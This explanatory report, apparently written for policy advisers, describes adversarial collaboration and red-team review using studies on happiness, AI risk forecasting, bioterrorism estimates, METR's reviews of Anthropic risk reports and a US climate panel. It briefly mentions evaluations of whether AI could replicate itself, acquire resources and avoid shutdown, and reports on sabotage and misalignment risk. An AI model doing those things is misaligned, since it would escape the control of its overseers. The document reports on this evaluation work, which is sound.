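Shafqat and colleagues then applied their method to a larger collection of 1,893 documents, 80% of which were news, media and blog pieces. They found that the documents more often framed AI as transforming work than as eliminating jobs. An advocate could report this as "a review of 1,893 documents found that AI transforms jobs rather than destroying them", although Shafqat and colleagues say that their findings are not estimates of AI's effect on the labour market.

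Page and colleagues ask reviewers to report any automation tools they used. When a review relied on AI, the official should look for a sample that people also checked by hand and the number of relevant studies the model missed in that sample.

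## Using adversarial collaboration

A team of reviewers can establish what the studies on wage insurance found, but the advocates who wrote the two briefs may still reject the result. If they instead agree on a test and report the result together, each has a motive to look for flaws in the other's baseline, sample and causal explanation, so they do much of the official's checking for her.

### Where the method comes from

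The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he describes his dislike of "angry science", the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. Critics in these exchanges tend to caricature an opponent's position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and claim to have destroyed the position.

Kahneman had also learned that evidence rarely changes people's minds. About forty years before the lecture, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible explanation of why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his view. Kahneman called this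 the "15 IQ point benefit". It is hard to reason forward from a theory to a result that seems to contradict it, but easy to work backward once the result is known, so people can in good faith go back on what they agreed a result would mean.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman set out a protocol for adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They thought it was new, but acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar.

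Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about how people judge Linda, an imaginary philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true. Kahneman thought people were judging by stereotype. Hertwig thought some of them read "and" as adding two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", and he proposed a clearer wording. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

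In the first experiment, students estimated that 25 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers. A different group, which saw Hertwig's clearer wording, estimated that 40 were both bank tellers and feminists, so the error persisted as Kahneman had predicted. Each man could then add one experiment. Hertwig removed an unrelated item from the questionnaire, and the error disappeared (the estimates were 21 and 22). Kahneman added several unrelated items, and the error returned (14 and 23). Nobody had predicted that unrelated items would matter so much. Neither man adopted the other's theory, but both accepted limits to their own.

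### The steps

For the dispute over wage insurance, the procedure might look like this:

1. Choose the parties. Each side needs someone whose allies would accept them as a spokesperson and who can imagine being wrong. The official could ask the two authors or let their organisations nominate people.
2. Have each party state the other's view until the other accepts the statement. The author of the reassuring brief would have to explain, to the alarmed author's satisfaction, why a minister might act before unemployment rises.
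3. Agree on cruxes and a test. A crux is a question whose answer would change what a party believes. Here it could be whether people who lose jobs that AI can do take larger pay cuts in their next job than other displaced workers. The statistics office could check this in tax records on recent layoffs.
4. Fix in advance what each result would mean. If the extra pay cut is above 10%, the reassuring author will support a pilot scheme. If it is below 3%, the alarmed author will stop asking for the money this year. Anything in between leaves both where they were.
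5. Appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust, ideally before they start negotiating over the test. The arbiter records the predictions, settles disputes and holds the data.
6. Publish one report with every party as an author. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion of a length agreed beforehand.

The 2001 protocol includes several rules that appear to come from experience with the process. The parties accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another after seeing the results. If one party refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened. Everyone works to deadlines because delays cause conflict.

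### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income but levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), which used more than a million real-time reports from Americans about how they felt. Happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness, both above and below $80,000.

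Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, jointly reanalysed Killingsworth's reports and grouped people by how happy they were. Happiness did level off with income, but only among the least happy 20%, where, according to Knowledge at Wharton, it rises until about $100,000 and then stops. Among people in the middle of the happiness range it rises steadily, and among the happiest it rises faster above $100,000. When the researchers combined the groups, the bends cancelled out and left the straight line that Killingsworth had found.

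This worked because the two sides disagreed about the shape of a curve and could check any proposed explanation against the same million reports. Under the explanation they found, each side had also been partly right, which must have made it easier to accept. The researchers on AI and jobs are in a harder position because the Danish and American teams use different records and define an adopting firm differently.

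This success has limits. Deaton did not take part, and the paper includes a note that readers should not take him as endorsing it. Killingsworth analyzed the data himself, contrary to the 2001 advice that the arbiter should control the data. The results are also correlational, so they don't show that a pay rise would make any particular person happier.

### How often minds change, and the cost

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough.

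Most of the 29 respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because the two sides argued at length over methods. Most also rated the result as better than their other work, and 27 would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Some projects are also very slow. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about expert intuition, took six or seven years to write one paper.

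Kahneman's defence of the method is that when a theorist keeps making new excuses for a theory, everyone except perhaps the theorist can eventually notice. This is encouraging for an official, because she has to make the decision and can learn from the result even if neither author will admit to being wrong.

### Twenty-two people on AI risk

The most thorough attempt to use the method on AI came from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which subject specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months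 of discussion changed neither group's estimates much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for worrying. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks to consider whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

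| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11: nine superforecasters and two specialists | 11: AI safety researchers and generalists who know AI well |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

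The participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators stepped in when discussion turned combative. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern, and most attended sessions where they could question experts on AI risk.

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, but the debate did not cause all of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so it isn't clear which way they moved as a group.

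### Scoring the cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. They turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes, and four into questions that participants spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes.

The institute scored each question in two ways. One of these, *value of information*, measures how much the answer would be expected to change one person's belief. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance that the answer to a question will be "yes". A "yes" would lower her forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The question is only about 5% as informative as an oracle who could tell her whether the catastrophe will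 happen. In each group, at least half of the people had a question that scored at least 5 to 10%.

*Value of discrimination* measures how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. These invented forecasts show how it works.

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 60% | 10% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe if "yes" | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
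| Forecast of catastrophe if "no" | 15% | 0.5% | 14.5 points |
| Forecast now | 24% | 1% | 23 points |

If the real chance of a "yes" is 35%, halfway between their two estimates, the expected gap once they know the answer is 18 points (0.35 × 24.5 + 0.65 × 14.5), 5 points less than the current 23. But if they had both put the chance at 35% from the start, their forecasts would already be 18 points apart (20.25% and 2.25%), and the answer would not be expected to narrow the gap. A question can bring two people's forecasts closer on average only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is, unless an answer would reverse which of them has the higher forecast.

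This helps explain the disappointing result. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but disagreed about extinction, so near-term questions could not explain much of the gap. The best crux in the 2023 project was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown before 2030. For a typical pair, learning the answer was expected to cut the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

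The two groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were about whether researchers would learn to make AI do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes for both groups. So an author who cites layoffs as evidence of extinction risk, or the absence of layoffs as reassurance, is unlikely to persuade the other side.

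### Was the small movement a failure?

The project failed to persuade participants but was moderately successful at finding out why they disagreed. Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, which is evidence against the idea that they disagreed because they misunderstood each other. They also agreed on far more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. They gave similar odds of AI causing some very bad outcome within a thousand years (30% for the sceptics, 40% for the concerned). They differed mostly on speed, with the median date at which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future being 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

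One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary drew the harsher conclusion that an argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their predictive record is strong evidence against it, and that people who work on AI safety have personal reasons to overrate it. This is a serious point, but it depends on the superforecasters being good judges of AI in particular.

The 2023 sceptics all came from a 2022 tournament in which forecasters gave low probabilities to the AI progress that followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers had become known. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal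 level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were too optimistic about green technology. The track record is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of slow AI progress, but it gives an official little help in judging whether the sceptics are wrong about extinction by 2100.

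She may not need to know. Under the earlier rule, the threshold for acting is the cost divided by the avoidable loss. If a safety measure would cost 1 billion and could prevent a loss of 10 trillion, the threshold is 0.01%, and both groups' medians are above it. If it would cost 100 billion, the threshold is 1%, and only the concerned group would support the measure. Some sceptics said a 1% risk was high, and one thought it called for the same policy response as a 25% risk.

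The project's weakest point is its small size. It involved 22 people, whom the organisers chose partly for being collaborative, over two months, so it can't rule out that more argument would work. The institute asks whether fewer people, meeting in person over a longer period, would do better. It also hoped to find stronger cruxes, so the 5% figure applies to the best of the questions it tried.

The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their forecasts if somebody demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real AI system. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts as researchers test newer models would therefore be cheap and useful.

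The journal *Risk Analysis* published the project in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about "the limits" of the method. Anyone citing it should use the journal version, because Longterm Wiki's online catalogue entry, *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, lists four unrelated authors and the year 2017 above a cached copy with the correct names.

### A joint essay without a test

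In a lighter version of adversarial collaboration, the two sides write a joint document without running a test. Two widely read essays from April 2025 disagreed about the future of AI. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would transform the world radically within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted gradual change, like that from electricity or the internet. That July, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for a strongly held disagreement about the next few years and found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which the others rewrote until it represented their views.

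Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. Some are forecasts. AI could beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, would probably not arrive before 2029. In early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. Others concern policy. Nobody has solved how to make AI act as people intend, AI should not control critical systems, developers should accept independent audits, and governments should watch for companies secretly automating their own research.

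Someone who reads the essay a year later should treat its forecasts as a record of what each camp thought in 2025. The *AI 2027* authors only barely accepted the forecast about strong AGI. They thought its arrival in 2027 was plausible, but three of them gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. When they published *AI 2027*, the same three had given 2028, 2031 and 2031, so within months their medians had slipped by two to four years.

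Dates that move so fast may have moved again, so the official should ask both camps for their current dates before quoting the essay. Citing it as proof that both camps expect nothing drastic before 2029 would misrepresent one of them.

The policy points should last longer, because the collaborators chose measures that make sense whichever picture is right. An independent audit, for example, is useful if AI progresses slowly and more useful if it progresses fast. For an official, these points were the valuable part of the exercise, and they took a workshop and some rounds of editing to produce.

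### Separating progress from effects

The two briefs on wage insurance could differ because one author expects much more capable AI, or because both expect similar AI but disagree about its effects. An official who can't tell which reason applies won't know what evidence to ask for.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that asked about AI progress separately from its economic effects. From October 2025 to February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public estimated how likely various levels of AI progress were by 2030. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. On average, economists and AI experts barely disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

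Economists then forecast how they expected the American economy to turn out, and how it would turn out if AI progressed rapidly, which they gave a 14% chance. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

| Economists' median forecasts for 2050 | As they expect it to turn out | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
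| Share of adults in the labour force | 58% | 55% |

The labour-force participation rate was 62.6% in 2025. About half of the fall in the rapid-progress scenario, equivalent to some 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. Learning that progress will be rapid would lower the median forecast by only 3 percentage points. Yet even assuming rapid progress, economists' 80% range for the rate in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. Most of their uncertainty is therefore about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and better measurements of AI's abilities would do little to reduce it.

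This survey isn't an adversarial collaboration, since nobody had to understand an opponent or sign a joint report. Its forecasts of AI progress also predate most of the advances of 2026. But a conditional forecast, such as "if AI gets this good, employment will fall by this much", can stay useful after the probability of the condition changes. The official can email both of her authors the same two questions. If they agree on progress but differ on effects, she can look for cruxes in how firms and workers respond, such as how quickly displaced workers find new jobs.

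She should also notice which policies the economists were asked about. Almost 72% supported retraining for workers, which they expected to raise the labour-force share by 1 percentage point in the rapid scenario. The survey covered better unemployment insurance but not wage insurance, so neither author can cite it for or against the minister's scheme.

### Objections

The parties to an adversarial collaboration have no mandate to speak for everyone on their side. Kahneman recalls that his allies and Klein's both disapproved of their working together. In the AI-risk project, staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, recommended many of the concerned participants, while the sceptics were mostly professional-grade forecasters. Neither group represented AI companies, or people who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The official should treat the outcome as the view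 of the named participants, and ask each side's organisations who would reject it. Isch and colleagues suggest that if the leading proponents of a view refuse to take part, organisers could recruit people on the edge of that camp. A refusal is weak evidence that a group has something to hide, since a small charity may not have the time.

Unequal resources are harder to fix. A company can assign a team of economists to the project while a union has one researcher working on it at weekends. One participant told Isch and colleagues that the process was stressful at first because the opponent was about ten times more accomplished. The side that puts in more time isn't always the one you might expect, and in the AI-risk project the sceptics put in more than twice as many hours. The official can pay both sides for the same number of hours and have the arbiter's staff run the analysis. If one party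 owns the only data, as AI companies often do, the arbiter needs full access before the parties agree on a test, because otherwise the company can choose what its opponent is able to find.

Agreement can also be so vague that it commits nobody to anything. Both camps in the joint essay accept that AI will be at least as important as the internet, but Narayanan and Kapoor mean something like the internet, and the *AI 2027* authors mean a stage on the way to something far larger. A claim that something is "possible" by 2028 is nearly impossible to get wrong. Beside each agreed sentence, the parties should write an observation that would show it was false, and beside each agreed policy, the most they would be willing to spend on it. Even specialists find precise wording difficult. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on AI risk pointed out that one version of a crux would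 be far harder for AI to satisfy than the others.

For someone advising a minister, the most damaging objection is that the answers come too late. Most of the 2023 cruxes resolve in 2030, and only 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved when researchers checked them. If the decision is due in months, the two authors should look for a crux that existing data can answer, as Killingsworth and Kahneman did. One candidate is the pay of workers who have already lost their jobs. If there is no such crux, the minister can make a smaller decision now, such as starting a pilot scheme, and the two authors can write down which figures, on which date, should make her expand or close it.

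## Using red-team review

Adversarial collaboration needs both authors to take part. If one refuses, or the minister has to decide within weeks, the official can still commission a red-team review, hiring people to find each brief's faults. The name comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. AI companies use "red-teaming" to mean trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that they can fix it. If a brief says that a company "extensively red-teamed" its model, the official learns that the company tested the model, but not whether anyone checked the brief.

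### The steps

For the two briefs on wage insurance, the procedure might look like this:

1. Appoint critics who know different things and gain from finding faults. The official could hire a labour economist, a statistician and someone who has run a benefits scheme, and pay them for their time plus a bonus for each serious fault.
2. Give the critics the sources, the data and the calculations behind the brief.
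3. Appoint an arbiter with no stake in wage insurance. The arbiter merges duplicates and decides which faults undermine the conclusion, which damage a single claim and which are trivial.
4. Let the author reply, then publish the criticisms, the replies and the arbiter's grades together.
5. Record what changed, including any claim that the author withdrew.

The same critics should review both briefs for the same number of hours, because the brief that gets more scrutiny will nearly always have the longer list of faults.

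### What critics found, and what it cost

*The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes a trial of most of these steps on a single manuscript, which Nicholas Coles and three co-authors were about to submit to a journal. The organisers chose five critics from 22 volunteers. Four covered the subject, the study's design, the statistics and the code, and the fifth was a wildcard. Each received $200, full access to the materials, data and code, and three weeks to report errors. The organisers also promised a donation to charity for each critical error. Ruben Arslan, the neutral arbiter, read the reports and the authors' responses and decided which errors counted as critical.

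The critics sent in 107 reports, in which Arslan found 18 separate critical issues. Five were major, meaning that they might invalidate the study's conclusions. Two of these were unknown limitations of the study's key manipulation (what the researchers varied between participants). The others were a poor calculation of how many participants the study needed, a misreported statistical test and missing information about the sample. The exercise cost $1,660 ($1,000 in fees and $660 in donations), or $332 for each major error, not counting the arbiter's and authors' time. Coles and his co-authors held the paper back and started a new study to deal with some of the problems.

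Without an arbiter, someone hostile to the paper could have announced that experts had found 107 errors in it, even though that number mostly reflects how hard five people looked.

Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that the procedure is feasible, and one volunteered manuscript can't show more than that. They had ruled out rewarding critics with co-authorship, because a co-author who criticised too harshly could make her own paper unpublishable. In interviews, the critics said that the donations hardly motivated them and that they were happy to look for errors for decent pay. So the official probably doesn't need elaborate bounties, as long as the critics' fees don't depend on the brief surviving the review.

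Red-team review has also been tested once on a literature review, which is closer to an advocacy brief than an experiment is. The Estimating the Reliability & Robustness of Research (ERROR) programme pays people to look for mistakes in highly cited papers whose authors agree to it. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* covers ERROR's first completed review, which appeared in May 2024. The psychologist Russell Poldrack examined a 2018 literature review in which Jan Wessel concluded that about 40% of studies using a common test of inhibition had set it up badly. Poldrack checked 10% of the papers Wessel had reviewed. He found some values that Wessel had copied incorrectly, some papers that his search had missed and a coding mistake in a figure, none of which changed the result.

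Wessel then had his trainees recheck every paper. They found more mistakes and made new ones, and he calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error without noticing. The journal's editor decided no correction was necessary.

Checking a random sample of a brief's citations is a good way to learn how careful the author was, but it can easily miss a particular mistake. Suppose 8 of 80 citations are wrong. A critic who checks 8 at random has a 59% chance of catching at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10%, and that one might be the citation that the recommendation depends on. Critics should therefore check all the citations that matter most and sample the rest.

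Poldrack also says he was checking whether Wessel had done the work correctly, not critiquing the design or the interpretation. A brief with a misleading denominator or a bad causal claim could pass that kind of check, so the official's instructions to critics should mention both problems.

### Reviewers who publish their own estimates

Critics can make their own estimates as well as list faults. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much future AI could raise the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti works at GovAI, the research centre whose biological-risk citations the pseudonymous blogger audited in 2023. Nearly every step takes judgement, so Righetti paid eleven people to work through the same model with their own numbers.

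Six of the eleven forecasters were specialists, whom Righetti chose partly because their published work took different views. The other five were superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute recommended for the quality of their earlier answers. Righetti did not know the superforecasters' opinions. The specialists got $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400. All eleven read a draft of the argument and were advised to spend about five hours on their forecasts. They gave a low and a high value for each input, saw the model's result, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from it. Righetti summarised the answers and reasons for the whole group, and everyone could then revise their answers.

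The table compares the estimates for today with those for a hypothetical future AI system that crosses two ability thresholds defined in the report, assuming no new safeguards.

| | Righetti | Median of all eleven | Median of the six specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of such an epidemic, today | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly probability with the future AI | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
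| Expected deaths a year, today | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with the future AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Increase in expected deaths | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

Righetti's abstract describes the reviewers' medians as similar to the author's. They are similar relative to the uncertainty, since the eleven reviewers' estimates of deaths with the future AI ranged from 550 to 250,000 a year. But a minister considering safeguards cares most about the increase in deaths, and the reviewers' figure for that is half of Righetti's, while the specialists' is a sixth. These increases are rough because they come from subtracting medians, and a different person may be in the middle each time. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year and argues that this would count as severe harm under the framework OpenAI uses to assess its models. At the same value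 per death, the reviewers' 6,000 would be worth about $50 billion, although OpenAI's definition also covers harm to "thousands of people", which either figure could satisfy.

The medians also conceal a lot of disagreement. For some inputs, the ranges that individual reviewers gave did not even overlap.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's figures and reasoning before they gave their own. Righetti acknowledges this trade-off and presents the exercise alongside a larger survey whose respondents had not seen the authors' estimates. There was also no arbiter, as Righetti picked the specialists, summarised the answers and contacted people whose answers contained clear errors. An official using this method could easily fix most of these problems by having someone else run the exercise and collecting the reviewers' estimates before they read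 the author's. Even with these flaws, readers of Righetti's report can see where the reviewers differ from the author and by how much, which is rare.

### Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

AI companies also summarise evidence on the safety of their own models, and they have an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The testing organisation METR reviewed that argument.

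METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the section's main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up only with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

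METR graded each objection as minor, significant or critical by whether it threatened the report's main conclusion. It rated the wide answer box as significant, and the small sample and the survey's leading title as minor. It graded nothing as critical because it agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that view on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. On the original report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. An official's claim table needs the same distinction between "false" and "not supported by these sources".

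METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one assessing the report as METR received it and the other allowing for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. An appendix lists the differences, so readers can see that the criticism about the missing answer led to a promised correction and the criticism of the answer box did not.

The arrangement had weaknesses. Anthropic could veto publication, and METR graded its own objections. Anthropic didn't use the veto and redacted nothing. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, gives an example of a reply to reviewers. Anthropic published it with an internal review and METR's review. The company wrote that it largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every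 concern, and had chosen to publish before resolving the disagreements.

Since then the reviewers have gained access, but readers can check less of what they saw. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was done under the older terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic kept its veto but again redacted nothing.

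The deeper access produced its first result in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The commentator Brinsa (2026) gives one reason in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two was plausible. Outsiders could not have detected this framing choice from the public report. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

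METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An official should treat such conclusions as testimony from a named expert who has seen the files. They are valuable, but she can't check them herself.

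She can ask who chose the critics. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that questions remain about both the science and the independence of the field. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report and had not used it. An evaluator that will need the company's cooperation again has a reason to be lenient, though METR's finding about the threshold suggests that METR was not, at least this time.

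### The Climate Working Group

The best-known recent attempt to have critics challenge a scientific consensus went badly. In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose four scientists and an economist to write a review of the dangers of climate change. All five had questioned mainstream views on the subject. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was then preparing to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which is the basis for federal limits on emissions. The Energy Department released the review that July. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026), EPA's repeal proposal cited the review 22 times.

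The defenders' argument deserves consideration, because a panel whose members all agree can overlook its own mistakes, which is the usual reason for appointing a red team. *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (Curry, 2025) reprints the foreword, in which Wright wrote that media coverage leaves many people with an exaggerated or incomplete view of climate change and invited public comment. Judith Curry was one of the DOE report's five authors. A department spokesman told reporters that climate science was "far from settled".

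More than 85 scientists responded to the Department of Energy's Climate Working Group report within the 30-day comment period. Their 459-page response, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, edited by Dessler and Kopp (2025), objects in part to selective citation and framing. NPR's *Dozens of scientists find errors in a new Energy Department climate report* gives two examples. The working group wrote that rising carbon dioxide could be a net benefit to American farming but left out the damage to crops from heat and extreme weather. It also wrote that there was no evidence of more intense "meteorological" drought, which means low rainfall. Higher temperatures dry out the land even when rainfall stays the same, so this choice of outcome hid a real change.

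The two sides then disagreed about whether the criticism mattered. According to DeSmog's *Scores of Climate Experts Condemn Trump Climate Report as 'Junk Science'*, Curry told reporters that she had skimmed the response and not spotted anything that would change the group's conclusions. Andrew Dessler, who led the response, called the group's report a "rats' nest of bad arguments".

In *Science is Not Team Sport*, Pielke (2025) found faults in both documents. Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote *The Honest Broker*, thought the group was fairly strong on his own subjects, extreme weather and emissions scenarios, and that the response contained false statements about them. He isn't a neutral judge, since he complains that the response ignored his research and Dessler has called him a climate denier. The response says that the absence of statistically significant trends does not mean that nothing is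 changing. Pielke calls this wrong, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines climate change as a change that can be identified. The response is right about the statistics, because a real trend can be too small to detect in a short or noisy record, but Pielke is right that the official definition is narrower. A neutral specialist could have settled this briefly, but no one was assigned to do so.

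The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the evidence since 2009 rather than starting a debate with the five authors. According to their briefing slides for *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), the committee members were chosen for expertise, served without pay and had their work peer reviewed. The Environmental Defense Fund's *National Academies of Science Report* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and is now supported by stronger evidence.

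On 30 January 2026, federal judge William Young ruled that the department had broken a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to meet in public, open their records and have a fairly balanced membership. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had brought the lawsuit. The department said the group had only exchanged facts with an official, but Young held that it had given policy advice. Records released under his orders show that the group met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

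Young did not rule on the science, so a brief that says "a court found the climate report to be false" would be wrong. He also refused to stop the department from using the report or keeping it online. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he considered the release of the records a sufficient remedy and dismissed EPA from the case.

Two weeks later EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. One argument in its proposal had relied heavily on a draft of the group's report, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The final rule rests on the agency's reading of the Clean Air Act, and E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports a footnote in which EPA, citing commenters' concerns, declined to rely on the group or its report. The report ended up useless for its sponsors' purpose, but the criticism did not change the decision. A record of what changed after a red-team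 review should list the effect on the report's use separately from the effect on the decision.

| What the procedure needed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Balance | The Secretary chose five people who all doubted the mainstream view |
| Openness | The group met privately, and the public first saw its work when EPA published its proposal |
| Right of reply | Scientists whose work the group had criticised could answer only after publication. One of the response's editors, Robert Kopp, said the group had misrepresented his research |
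| Arbiter | Nobody neutral graded the group's claims or the 459 pages of objections |

A red team can be one-sided because its job is to find faults. Its objections still need to be answered and judged. The department skipped both steps and presented the objections as an assessment of the science. It said its own researchers had reviewed the report internally, but according to The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025), the critics said the peer review required by government rules had not taken place.

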